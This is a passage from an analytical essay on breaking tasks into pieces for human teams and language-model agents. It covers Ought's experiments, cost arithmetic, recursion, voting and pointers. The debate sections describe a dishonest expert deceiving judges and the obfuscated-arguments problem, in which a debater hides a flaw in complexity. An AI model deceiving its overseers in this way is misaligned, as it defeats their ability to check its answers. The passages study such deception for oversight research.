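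Other microtask research suggests that switching also slows people down. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found in *Chain Reactions* that people finished simple writing microtasks faster when the previous one was of the same type. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that breaks between microtasks make the whole job take much longer than doing it in one continuous run. Mosaic participants moved between workspaces, and possibly between questions, every 90 seconds, so switching probably slowed them somewhat too.

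Ought published no comparable data on quality, so it is unknown whether Mosaic's teams made fewer mistakes than solo readers on the questions they finished. By 2019 Ought was planning to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote, because even skilled participants made avoidable errors. With three voters on every step, a task that already takes 12 times as long would take 36 times as long.

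### Is coordination the scarce resource?

In August 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth cited Relay in an argument against relying on decomposition. He argued that people are bad at splitting problems that nobody has split before, which he thought anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees should know, and that Relay failed just as he would have predicted. One participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the puzzle in a single turn. This is one player's recollection, and Prize Strings doesn't fit it.

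The argument rests more on ordinary organisations than on Relay. Wentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020) gives the example of a car dealership whose marketing staff advertise particular cars without the salespeople knowing which. The two groups don't sit together or talk much, so a customer who calls about an advertised car gets a confused answer. To estimate how costly such problems are, Wentworth looks at what people earn for solving them. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers spend their days connecting other people, and those who connect more people tend to earn more. He explains this by saying that travel and communication have become cheap while human brains have stayed the same, so coordination is now the bottleneck.

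High pay is indirect evidence of scarce coordination, since entrepreneurs and developers are also paid for taking risks and having access to capital. Even if coordination is scarce in the economy as a whole, we can't work out from salaries how many extra hours a team needs to answer a reading question. Wentworth doesn't deny that groups get more done. A hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do the job alone. He doubts that they can do so when each of them handles only a small piece, though he accepts that some work, such as an assembly line, does divide that way.

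The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that these intuitions may not apply to the proposal Wentworth was criticising, an idealised tree of copies of one worker devised by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Real employees have different interests, and they are expensive, so companies limit how many people they use to coordinate. The copies would want the same thing, and if they cost almost nothing, the tree could have as many coordinators as needed. Dai pointed out that economic theories of why firms exist depend on people having different interests, and that without that assumption most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear. Dai was sceptical of the tree for other reasons, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still fall short.

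Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems. He also argued that if more coordinators were the solution, companies would already spend a large part of their budgets on them. He admitted that this argument might be flawed because managers do the hiring and may not want rivals.

Ought's experiments bear on the first half of Dai's objection. Mosaic's participants were volunteers with a common goal and no obvious reason to mislead each other, and they still needed something like 12 times as long, so conflicting interests can't explain much of the slowdown. But unlike copies of one AI model, they differed in knowledge and habits. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that a company has to teach a protocol for working together to every employee, while a protocol for copies of one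 model only has to be worked out once. Wentworth accepted this and said that, if the case for decomposition depends on it, someone should test it on people now. Neither Mosaic nor Relay tested it, because Mosaic's norms never settled and most of Relay's players were new to the game.

Relay is even less useful for deciding between the two sides, because Shah also expected trouble. Before anyone had played, he predicted that a puzzle that takes one person about five hours would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns. That would be over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, but was unsure how large the slowdown would be.

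The other half of Dai's objection, about cheap labour, depends on whether splitting work only multiplies the hours it takes. If it does, a factor of 12 hardly matters once an hour of work costs a hundredth of what it used to. But Wentworth thinks more spending can't fix some of the losses. Someone who knows too little about a field to tell a real expert from a convincing fraud also knows too little to choose an adviser who could, and hiring a thousand advisers doesn't solve that. Ought's sessions stopped after an hour, so its data can't show whether participants who hadn't found an answer needed more time or would never have found it.

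## How fast do calls and hours grow as tasks get harder?

If labour is cheap, a group can reasonably take 12 times as long as one person, provided the factor stays near 12 as questions get harder. Ought's sessions covered too narrow a range of difficulty to test whether it does. Some arithmetic shows when the factor would stay constant and when it would grow.

### Counting the workspaces in a tree

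Suppose every question leads to b subquestions and the tree goes d levels below the root. The root is one workspace, the next level has b, the one after that has b × b, and so on. The total is

1 + b + b<sup>2</sup> + … + b<sup>d</sup> = (b<sup>d+1</sup> − 1) / (b − 1)

With five subquestions per question and 90 seconds per workspace, as in most of the Mosaic sessions, the work adds up like this:

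| Levels below the root | Workspaces | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 156 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 781 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 98 |

Each extra level multiplies the work by about five. Bringing in a new person whenever an answer arrives, as Ought preferred, nearly doubles the work, because each answer requires another session in the workspace above. The five-level tree would then take 7,811 sessions, or 195 hours.

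If workers ask all their subquestions at once, the five-level tree takes only eleven sessions in a row, six on the way down and five on the way back up, or about a quarter of an hour. But the bottom level alone then needs 3,125 people working at once. Ten volunteers sharing the 98 hours would each work for about ten hours.

How much this matters depends on how much easier the subquestions are than the question above them. Here, difficulty is the number of 90-second sessions one person would need to answer the question alone. If each of the five subquestions contains a fifth of the work, a question that takes one person 125 sessions needs 156 workspaces, which is only 25% more. The overhead stays at about 25% for harder questions, because the tree gets a new level only when the question gets five times harder.

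Now suppose that each subquestion is still half as hard as its parent, because its worker has to establish much of the same background. A question that takes one person 8 sessions (12 minutes) then has three levels and 156 workspaces, and takes the team about 20 times as much work. Every doubling of the difficulty adds a level and multiplies the workspaces by five. The team does 49 times as much work as one person on a 24-minute question, and 122 times as much on a 48-minute question, which takes the team 98 hours of work.

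Mosaic's figures look more like this second case. Its teams needed 40 to 80 workspaces for questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes, and a clean split would have needed fewer than ten. But the sessions covered one kind of question at one level of difficulty, so they can't show whether the factor rises with difficulty.

Keeping trees shallow avoids the growth but gives up most of what a tree can do in principle. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that language models that call themselves only to a fixed depth are no more powerful than a single model that keeps summarizing its own notes. If the depth can grow with the problem, models with fairly small contexts can solve any problem solvable in exponential time, including problems far beyond what a plain model with the same context can solve. Using that extra power can take exponentially many steps, however, so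 this result doesn't reduce the hours in the table.

### Reusing answers

The formula treats every subquestion as new. If a share r of them has already come up elsewhere in the tree, and the system recognises them, only b × (1 − r) subquestions per question need a new workspace. That smaller number replaces b in the formula. For the five-level tree with five subquestions per question:

| Share of subquestions reused | New subquestions per question | Workspaces | Hours of work |
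|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3,906 | 98 |
| 40% | 3 | 364 | 9 |
| 60% | 2 | 63 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1 | 6 | 0.15 |

The savings are so large because a reused answer also saves everything that would have grown beneath it.

To save more work, Ought suggested putting off a subtask until someone needs its answer, then answering it only in as much detail as that person needs. A worker who asks her subquestions one at a time and can usually stop after three also gets a tree of 364 workspaces. But she has to wait for each answer before asking the next question, so she loses some of the time that parallel work would save.

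Reusing answers should help most in the trees that grow fastest. A question that one person can answer in 48 minutes can't require finding out 3,125 different things, so most of the questions at the bottom level must be repeats. However, Ought's simple cache would miss any repeat that was worded differently.

### Two months on one question

In October 2019 Ought gave several reasons, besides the size of the trees, for switching from producing answers in pieces to evaluating them. It thought that if experts or AI systems trained in the ordinary way can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild those answers from small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And judgments of which answer is better give an AI system a score to improve on in training, whereas examples of good work don't show how bad a near miss is.

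In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Because of the 650-character limit, she never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it, and each gave her an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick her into accepting a plausible wrong answer. She could ask up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it.

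Each of her questions also received two rival answers, and a different judge had to choose between them under the same rules, with six questions of their own. The process ends only when the judges at the bottom choose without asking anything.

If every judge used all six questions, the tree would have 43 workspaces with two levels below the root and 259 with three. One real tree reached 42 subquestions, or 43 workspaces with the root, though Ought didn't describe its shape. It took 195 assignments by 22 participants, and after more than two months nobody had chosen an answer at the root. That is about three assignments a day, so the participants probably spent much more of that time waiting for each other than working. Ought called the tree an extreme example. But it couldn't learn from unfinished trees whether a strategy led judges to the honest answer, and it had not yet shown that the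 method worked reliably.

The film-review experiment of Ought (2020) used trees only two levels deep and needed about 32 judgments per top-level claim. Ought hoped that five-level trees would settle a wider range of claims, eventually including claims about whole collections of books. With the same 3.2 subclaims per claim and 7.5 judgments per step, a five-level tree would have about 150 steps and need more than 1,100 judgments per top-level claim.

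### Following one branch

Ought's remedy in 2019 was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path down the tree to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. A tree with six questions per judge and three levels then needs 4 workspaces instead of 259, and each further level adds one workspace instead of multiplying the total by six.

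This relies on the honest expert knowing where the other side's argument fails. In research on AI debate, where two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner, the case where the expert doesn't know is called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument so complicated that an equally able opponent can't find the flaw, and so can't tell which branch to choose.

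Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, calculated how much is lost by choosing branches at random instead. In their example, a debater, Alice, claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. She lists 66 such papers. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random and has a better than one in four chance of finding one that doesn't qualify. Alice then has to defend that paper by splitting the claim about it in the same way, and Bob picks again, until the pieces are simple enough for a human to judge.

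After three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of having reached a false statement at the bottom. If they repeat the debate 191 times, his chance of catching Alice at least once is 95%, while the full tree has 970,299 statements at the bottom. With q subclaims per claim and d levels, the full tree grows as q<sup>d</sup> and the number of debates as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where ρ measures how easily a few wrong subclaims could overturn the conclusion. Here q is 99 and ρ is 4.

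The saving depends on an argument that still holds when some of its steps fail. If Alice lists only 50 of the 99 papers, a single bad one overturns her majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is that fragile. Ought's film-review trees were as fragile as possible by this measure, because one failed step was enough to defeat a claim. For such a tree ρ equals q, so picking branches at random takes as much work as searching everything. Only an expert who can already see the weak step benefits from following one branch.

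Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules can do fundamentally better than ρ<sup>d</sup> if it uses the human judge only for yes-or-no verdicts. The proofs assume reliable verdicts, but Ought's film-review judges were far from reliable, and correcting for their errors would take more judgments at the bottom of every branch.

### What deeper trees cost language models

Hours can grow more slowly than the work when software agents run in parallel. In *Analytica*, Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026) tested a system on 736 economic, financial and political forecasts. The system splits each forecast into a tree of simpler propositions, uses agents with search or data tools to score the propositions at the bottom, and combines the scores on the way back up. A tree with 54 times as many nodes took only 12 times as long because many agents worked at once, and accuracy rose steadily as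 the trees got deeper. Working in parallel doesn't reduce the number of calls, though, so the cost grows faster than the running time.

The number of calls a task needs also depends on how the work grows with the length of the input. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses three kinds of task. Finding one phrase in a long text depends on the same few facts however long the text is. In OOLONG, a model has to label nearly every entry in a list and then count the labels, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. In OOLONG-Pairs, a variant, it has to consider nearly every pair of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, and a list of 2,000 has almost two million.

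In their system, the model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and sends them to other models, instead of reading the input directly. Those models may do the same, down to a maximum depth. GPT-5 ran the top level, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls below it.

| Set-up | OOLONG score | Cost per question | OOLONG-Pairs score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
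| Code, but no calls to other models | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Up to 1 level of calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Up to 2 levels | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Up to 3 levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Cost doesn't multiply with each level as it does in the formula, because the depth is a maximum and the model decides whether to recurse that far. On the pairs task, deeper recursion raised the score by 18 points for a few extra cents. Ordinary code may also reduce the number of calls, since a model can label each entry once and let a program compare the labels, which needs far fewer calls than there are pairs. The averages are rough, however, because the pairs task has only 20 questions. The $1.10 average also has a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have been very expensive.

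Weaker models did worse with the same freedom than without it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and allowed a second level of calls. When finding a phrase, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question reading the text directly, 89.3 seconds with one level of calls and 344.5 seconds with two, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%. Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6 when it read the input directly to 60 with one level and 55 with two.

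Wang ran 20 questions once per condition, so the drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions, but the slowdown of nearly a hundred times is too large to be chance. Token use did not grow to match, and on the phrase-finding task it fell slightly from one level to two. In one OOLONG run, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes producing fewer than 12,000 tokens, partly because it made new calls to check answers it already had. Wang blames the lack of any mechanism for stopping a model. A call budget like Ought's would have provided one.

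### When the notes take longer to read

Work that passes from one person to the next doesn't branch, so the extra hours come from the time each person spends catching up. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a problem would take one person an hour, and people work on it in ten-minute turns. If each person spends 4 minutes reading the notes, they add 6 minutes of progress, and the problem takes ten turns, or 100 minutes. A problem twice as long takes twice as many turns, so catching up adds two thirds to the time one person would need, however hard the problem is. With five-minute turns, each person has only one minute left to think, and the hour's work takes five hours.

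But notes usually get longer as the work advances. Suppose that reading takes 0.2 minutes for every minute of progress so far. The first person has nothing to read and adds 10 minutes. The second reads for 2 minutes and adds 8, the third reads for 3.6 minutes and adds 6.4, and so on. After n turns the total progress is

50 × (1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>) minutes

which gets closer and closer to 50 without ever reaching it. By then the notes take the full ten minutes to read.

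| Time the problem takes one person | Turns if reading always takes 4 minutes | Turns if reading time grows with progress |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 45 minutes | 8 | 11 |
| 49 minutes | 9 | 18 |
| 60 minutes | 10 | Never finished |

Growing notes do no harm on problems of up to half an hour, so a researcher who tested only short problems would find nothing wrong. With ten-minute turns, progress can't go beyond 50 minutes, however many turns are added. Longer turns raise this limit, which is the length of the turn divided by 0.2. Twenty-minute turns can therefore reach 100 minutes of progress, and they finish the one-hour problem in five turns.

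People can also keep the notes short, but then they leave things out, and their successors redo work or build on mistakes they can't see. Relay's 41-turn chain could have stalled for either reason, or because of the wrong line of code in it.

### A million steps

Some tasks avoid the problem because the next worker never needs to know more than the first one did. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Someone who takes over in the middle needs only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and that description is as short after half a million moves as at the start.

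Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt included a complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. Each call returned a move and the new position, and both went into the next call.

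Reading is cheap here, so the danger is error. A model that gets 99% of moves right will on average make its first mistake after about 100 moves, and in earlier tests leading models failed once the puzzle had more than five or six disks. The remedy was voting. For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, the right one wins with probability

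p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly how often the models erred, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting through all the moves without a mistake, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of a perfect run at this error rate, two votes are enough for a thousand steps, three for a million and four for a billion.

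The cost of the whole task is roughly

c × s × k / (p<sup>m−1</sup> × (2p − 1))

where s is the number of steps, c is the cost of one answer for one step, and m is the number of steps each agent does before the vote. With one step per agent, the cost grows as s × ln s, only slightly faster than the task itself. With more steps per agent, it eventually explodes, because two agents rarely agree on a long sequence if each has a chance of going wrong at every step. The table applies the formula to a million steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and a 95% chance of a perfect run.

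| Steps per agent | Votes ahead needed | Cost compared with one step per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2 | About 15,000 |

By this formula, the smallest pieces aren't quite the cheapest. The formula also leaves out one advantage of larger pieces, because it assumes that 100 steps cost 100 times as much as one, even when a single agent does them all and reads the rules and the strategy only once. On the other hand, it favours larger pieces by assuming that an agent's error rate doesn't rise as its own output gets longer. The formula does reliably show that the cost explodes once an agent has to do more steps than it can usually manage without a mistake.

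In the real run, the system solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three answers per move, or 3.1 million calls in total, and each answer was at least 256 tokens long, so the models wrote at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues projected that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would be cheapest. At its price of 20 cents per million tokens, 800 million tokens would cost about $160, plus the cost of reading the prompts. They chose GPT-4.1 mini because the service was more reliable, and estimated that it saved thousands of dollars compared with other proprietary models.

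Voting only works if the calls don't all make the same mistake. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept misreading which disk was on top. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, usually because the model had gone wrong early on. The system therefore threw away very long or badly formatted answers and asked again.

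A short program can solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and they supplied the plan and its steps themselves. In a smaller experiment, they left the splitting to the models. Agents split the multiplication of two five- or six-digit numbers into two simpler problems, split those again, and voted on each split, partial answer and combination. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones right.

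The number of calls is much less favourable than in the puzzle. A full tree with five levels of two-way splits has 31 problems to split, 31 pairs of answers to combine and 32 small problems to solve directly. If the system collects five proposals and three to five votes for each of these 94 steps, one multiplication takes between 750 and 940 calls. The puzzle took about three calls per move because the agents never had to decide what the next step was.

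## Can an agent pass on a reference instead of the information itself?

In the Towers of Hanoi run, everything the next worker needed fit into a few lines. A novel or a large data table won't fit, and a summary leaves things out. Ought proposed pointers for such material, so that the full text stays in one place and workers can open it when they need it.

### Passing on what nobody has read

In Ought's taxonomy, a worker puts square brackets around parts of a question to turn them into pointers. If she types "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" He can pass the first number to a third worker without seeing it himself, by asking a subquestion such as "Is #1 equal to 1?" Or he can type "View #2" to make 5019 appear in his workspace.

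The text behind a pointer can contain more pointers, so one worker can hand another a whole book. Suppose a worker receives the task "Summarize the book #1". She opens #1 and finds the first sentence and a pointer, #2, to the rest. In #2 she finds the second sentence and #3, and so on. If she opened them all, she would run out of time in the first chapter. But she can stop after a few sentences, ask someone else to summarize the part that starts at #4, and combine the reply with her own notes. Replies can contain pointers too, so a worker can also return an essay that is too long to fit on her colleague's page.

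Pointers make it possible to give the first worker a list of a million numbers to sort, because her instructions can be just "Sort #1", where #1 refers to the list. She might ask for the two halves of the list, have two people sort them, and have a third merge the results, all without seeing a single number. Sorting the list this way still takes about 20 million comparisons, which at five seconds each is 14 years of full-time work.

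Ought wanted the data behind a pointer never to change. A worker who sorts the list at #1 produces a new list with a new pointer, and #1 stays as it was. Otherwise a worker could alter data that someone elsewhere in the tree was relying on. To avoid this, she would have to know about the other person's work, and she doesn't have that context.

A worker can also ask for a pointer to the chain of questions that led to hers. For example, she may have to report the size of a football field without knowing which unit the asker needs. She can then pass the pointer to someone else and ask which unit would be most useful. Ought expected this kind of reasoning about a large tree of questions to be hard for people who each see a small part of it.

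### What short steps can compute

Recursion with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, because workers can use it to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves one cell at a time along a tape of symbols, following a fixed table of rules. Each worker does one step. She sees the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on either side. To write a 0 and move right, she makes a new left-hand tape, which is a 0 followed by a pointer to the old one, and opens the right-hand pointer to find the next symbol and a pointer to the rest. The workspace she needs is no larger after a billion steps than at the start.

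This result is weaker than it sounds. According to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a single language model that writes enough intermediate steps can also solve any computable problem, though much less efficiently. As Ought pointed out in its 2018 talk, workers who follow a program still need to have the program. If a group can't solve a problem with pointers, it is because its members couldn't devise the program in short pieces.

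In an Ought talk, Stuhlmüller gave an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook as an example of a hard case. Someone new to the book with only fifteen minutes can receive a pointer to it, but lacks the concepts a student builds up by solving the many easier exercises that come first. Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how to replace that learning.

### Hiding the question as well

Paul Christiano's meta-execution replaces even the wording of the question with pointers. A worker who would normally read a question and decide what to do next sees only "What action should we take in context #1?" and has to open #1 to learn anything about it. In Ought's illustration, opening #1 gives "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", opening #2 gives "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5", and opening #4 gives the letter R.

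Reading a question of ten five-letter words this way takes 110 openings. Each decision that one person could have made at a glance needs its own tree of workspaces.

Ought saw two advantages that might justify the extra work. Some text could make a reader malfunction, such as by manipulating them, and a group that examines it piece by piece may be able to handle it safely. Also, a decision made after opening only part of a question applies to every question that shares that part, so the system can reuse it. But someone still has to work out what the question means, and the judges of the film reviews made mistakes even with 200 characters of quotation, which is far more to go on than one letter.

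### Reusing an action whatever the pointer holds

Ought's simple cache works only on exact repeats, but pointers make it much more useful. If a worker acts without opening a pointer, her action can't have depended on the content behind it, so the system can reuse that action whatever that content is.

Suppose a worker is asked "What is the length of list #1?" She first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, she replies 0. If not, she asks for the rest of the list after its first item and gets #2, asks for the length of #2 and gets #3, then asks for 1 + #3 and returns the result. She never opens any of these references. Once the system has recorded how she handles one empty list and one non-empty list, it can repeat her steps for a list of any length. Without this automation, a list of a million items would need a million and one workspaces like hers. People then have to answer only the smaller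 questions, such as whether a particular list is empty.

Pointers also allow lazy expansion, which means doing the work behind a pointer only when somebody opens it. Ought describes a worker estimating how many dimes would fill a bathtub. She asks for a few ways to make the estimate and gets #2, a pointer to a list of five. Without reading the list, she asks someone to apply each approach in it and gets #3, a pointer to a list of five results. If she opens only two of the results, nobody needs to work out the other three.

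Even so, Ought warned that reusing most actions isn't enough when a tree of questions grows exponentially. With five subquestions per question and ten levels, a tree has 12.2 million workspaces, and a cache that handles 90% of them leaves 1.2 million for people to handle. The system has to handle whole branches automatically, as it does with the list.

### Two examples for a whole language

At the end of 2018, Derek Elkins, a research engineer at Ought, tested how far this kind of reuse could go. He had built Affable, a command-line program for answering questions recursively, which stores people's actions and can export them as readable code. Affable replaced an earlier program called Patchwork, while Mosaic remained a separate app for experiments with volunteers.

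The test used the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. For example, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives. Elkins worked through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two expressions, following the rules of the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating such expressions:

(λx.x)(λy.y), which gives λy.y

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which gives λw.w

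Ought reported that Affable could then evaluate all other lambda expressions without human help, including ones that raise numbers to powers and ones that run forever. Elkins checked this by reading the exported code.

Two examples can be enough because every expression is a variable, a function, or a function applied to something. The person choosing the next step needs to see only the outermost form and can leave the parts behind pointers, so each recorded step works for every expression of that form. The first example covers most of the rules, and the second probably adds the case where the machine must look past one variable (y) to find the value of another (x).

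However, Elkins already knew the procedure, so the test doesn't show whether isolated workers could have invented it. A question about why the hero of a novel crashed the car also doesn't come in three forms, and a worker can't make much progress on it without reading the novel.

### Choosing what to open

To answer a question about the novel, a worker has to open the right page, and "#4812" alone doesn't show whether it points to that page. The worker also needs a label that briefly describes the page's contents.

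Suppose the novel has 30,000 sentences of about 100 characters, and each workspace can take in 400 characters, the limit Ought suggested for Mosaic. If workers open the sentences in order, finding one could take 7,500 workspaces. With an index where each workspace shows eight 50-character labels and each label leads to eight more, five levels cover 32,768 sentences, so five workers can reach the right one.

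But each label at the top is a 50-character summary of almost 4,000 sentences, with all the limits of a short message, and whoever wrote it didn't know what the reader would ask. If each of the five workers picks the right label nine times out of ten, together they reach the right sentence 59% of the time. A worker who notices a wrong choice can go back and open something else, which the reader of an ordinary summary can't do, but she may not notice if the page she opened looks relevant.

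She might also answer without opening anything. Wang describes a run in which DeepSeek v3.2 had to find the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a long text that it could only reach through code and calls to other models. It replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. In nuclear physics, these are the numbers of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable, but they had nothing to do with the text. The model apparently recognised the phrase and answered from memory.

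Workers can also open too many pointers, and a worker who opens everything is no longer working on a small piece. In its early internal tests, Ought asked participants not to open too many pointers. It later dropped the request and relied on the limits built into Mosaic.

Research on messages between agents suggests what a good label should contain. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave two agents five paragraphs each and varied what they sent each other. Only two of the ten paragraphs were needed to answer the question. Sending only a conclusion worked badly because the partner also needed the evidence and needed to know what was still missing. The best format had separate fields for the action taken or needed next, the evidence behind it, and the result. With Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, agents using this format scored 61.5 and used 4,821 tokens per question,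 while agents that kept all their free-form messages scored 50.1 and used 8,857. These were small open models, and stronger ones may cope better with untidy messages.

### A contract sent three ways

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an orchestrator has a 50,000-token contract and five workers that each need a different 1,000-token clause. It can send every worker the full text, read the contract and send a 500-token summary, or send a file path and a list of clause headings (320 tokens in total) without reading the contract. The table counts each token once per reader.

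| What the orchestrator sends | Orchestrator reads | Each worker reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 50,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Summary | 50,000 | 500 | 52,500 |
| Pointer, and each worker opens the right clause at once | 320 | 1,320 | 6,920 |
| Pointer, and each worker opens three clauses | 320 | 3,320 | 16,920 |

The summary takes few tokens for the workers to read, but five clauses of 1,000 tokens can't fit into 500 tokens, so the workers would not see most of the wording. The pointer uses the fewest tokens and loses nothing, as long as the headings are good. If the contract has no headings, someone has to read all 50,000 tokens to write them.

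The table also makes the pointer look more efficient than it is, because a language model processes its whole context again with every call. A worker that opens ten clauses one at a time processes about 58,500 tokens, more than if it had read the whole contract once. The difference is smaller if the worker opens several clauses at once, and providers charge less for repeated text.

The savings are largest when no model has to read the data at all. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the task of finding molecules similar to a given one. One tool computes a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers, more than two million, and another searches for similar grids. An ordinary agent has to pass the grid through the model's context, and its run failed at that point. Labate and colleagues wrapped the tools so that large outputs go into memory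 and the model receives only a path. When the model gives this path to the next tool, the wrapper fetches the data. The task took 1,234 tokens on average with the wrapped tools, against an estimated 20.8 million for the full grid. An ordinary agent can extract the ingredients from a product's safety sheet, but the wrapped tools reduced that task from 6,411 tokens to 842 and from 43 seconds to 11. The search tool could use the grid without a description of it, but Labate and colleagues say that when the model itself must look at part of the data, the agent still needs a way to open selected pieces.

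### File paths and indexes

Some recent teams of agents exchange files much as Ought's workers exchange pointers. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, one subagent receives a file with the problem, breaks it into smaller propositions and returns a file. The orchestrator doesn't read the contents, but starts the next agent, such as a proof checker, with only the file that agent needs. This keeps the orchestrator's context small, but without reading the files it can't notice when one agent's finding changes another's task, as in Anthropic's code review example.

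*MarkovSim* (2026), which runs engineering simulations, uses a fixed format for the files one agent passes to the next. A human engineer approves a folder that describes the problem. The folder contains a text and the paths of the figures and data the text mentions. The planning agent starts from this folder and does not receive the earlier agent's messages. If the earlier agent rejected an approach, that information reaches the planning agent only if the format has a place to record it.

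Other systems attach pointers to summaries, which serve as labels. *Memex(RL)* (2026) moves an agent's old tool results and reasoning into a store and leaves a short summary with index numbers in its context, so the agent can fetch the originals. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) summarizes old messages in several layers and keeps a pointer to every original. Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, Volt, scored higher than Claude Code on OOLONG, the test of labelling and counting entries, at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens when both used Claude Opus 4.6. Volt also splits lists with loops built into the software, whereas recursive language models write their own loops. This makes Volt less flexible but guarantees that its loops end.

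### A prompt kept in a variable

The recursive language model (RLM) of Zhang and colleagues stores its prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the top-level model only the prompt's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to read the prompt, for example by printing a sample or splitting the text at its headings. It sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, so a large output can't fill its context. The code can also call other models and save their replies in new variables, which the top-level model needn't read. The final answer can itself be a variable, so it can be longer than any text the model could generate directly.

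In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder-480B had to list all pairs of users who had asked certain kinds of question. It had another model label nearly 800 questions in batches of 100, and saved the labels. Ordinary code then found 131 matching users and built the 8,515 pairs, so Qwen3-Coder didn't have to write them out. But it kept checking and redid the labelling several times, then typed a wrong answer itself instead of returning the variable that held the pairs. The run cost $1.12.

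Zhang and colleagues also tested two kinds of question about texts far too long for GPT-5's context window. The code questions are multiple-choice and cover collections of code of up to 4.2 million tokens. The BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent.

| Set-up with GPT-5 | Code questions | Cost per question | BrowseComp-Plus | Cost per question |
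|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24.0 | $0.13 | 0.0 | Not given |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | $1.31 | 70.5 | $0.57 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | Not given | 94.0 | Not given |
| RLM, no calls to other models | 58.0 | $0.18 | 88.0 | $0.44 |
| RLM, one level of calls | 62.0 | $0.11 | 91.3 | $0.99 |

Keeping the text outside the context clearly helped. The comparison with summaries is less fair, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them, and He and colleagues found that the size of the summarizer matters most. OpenCode did slightly better than the RLM when OpenCode had the text in a file, so an ordinary file path seems to be enough for finding things. But on OOLONG-Pairs, where nearly every entry matters, OpenCode with a file scored only 4.8, compared with 58.0 for an RLM with one level of calls.

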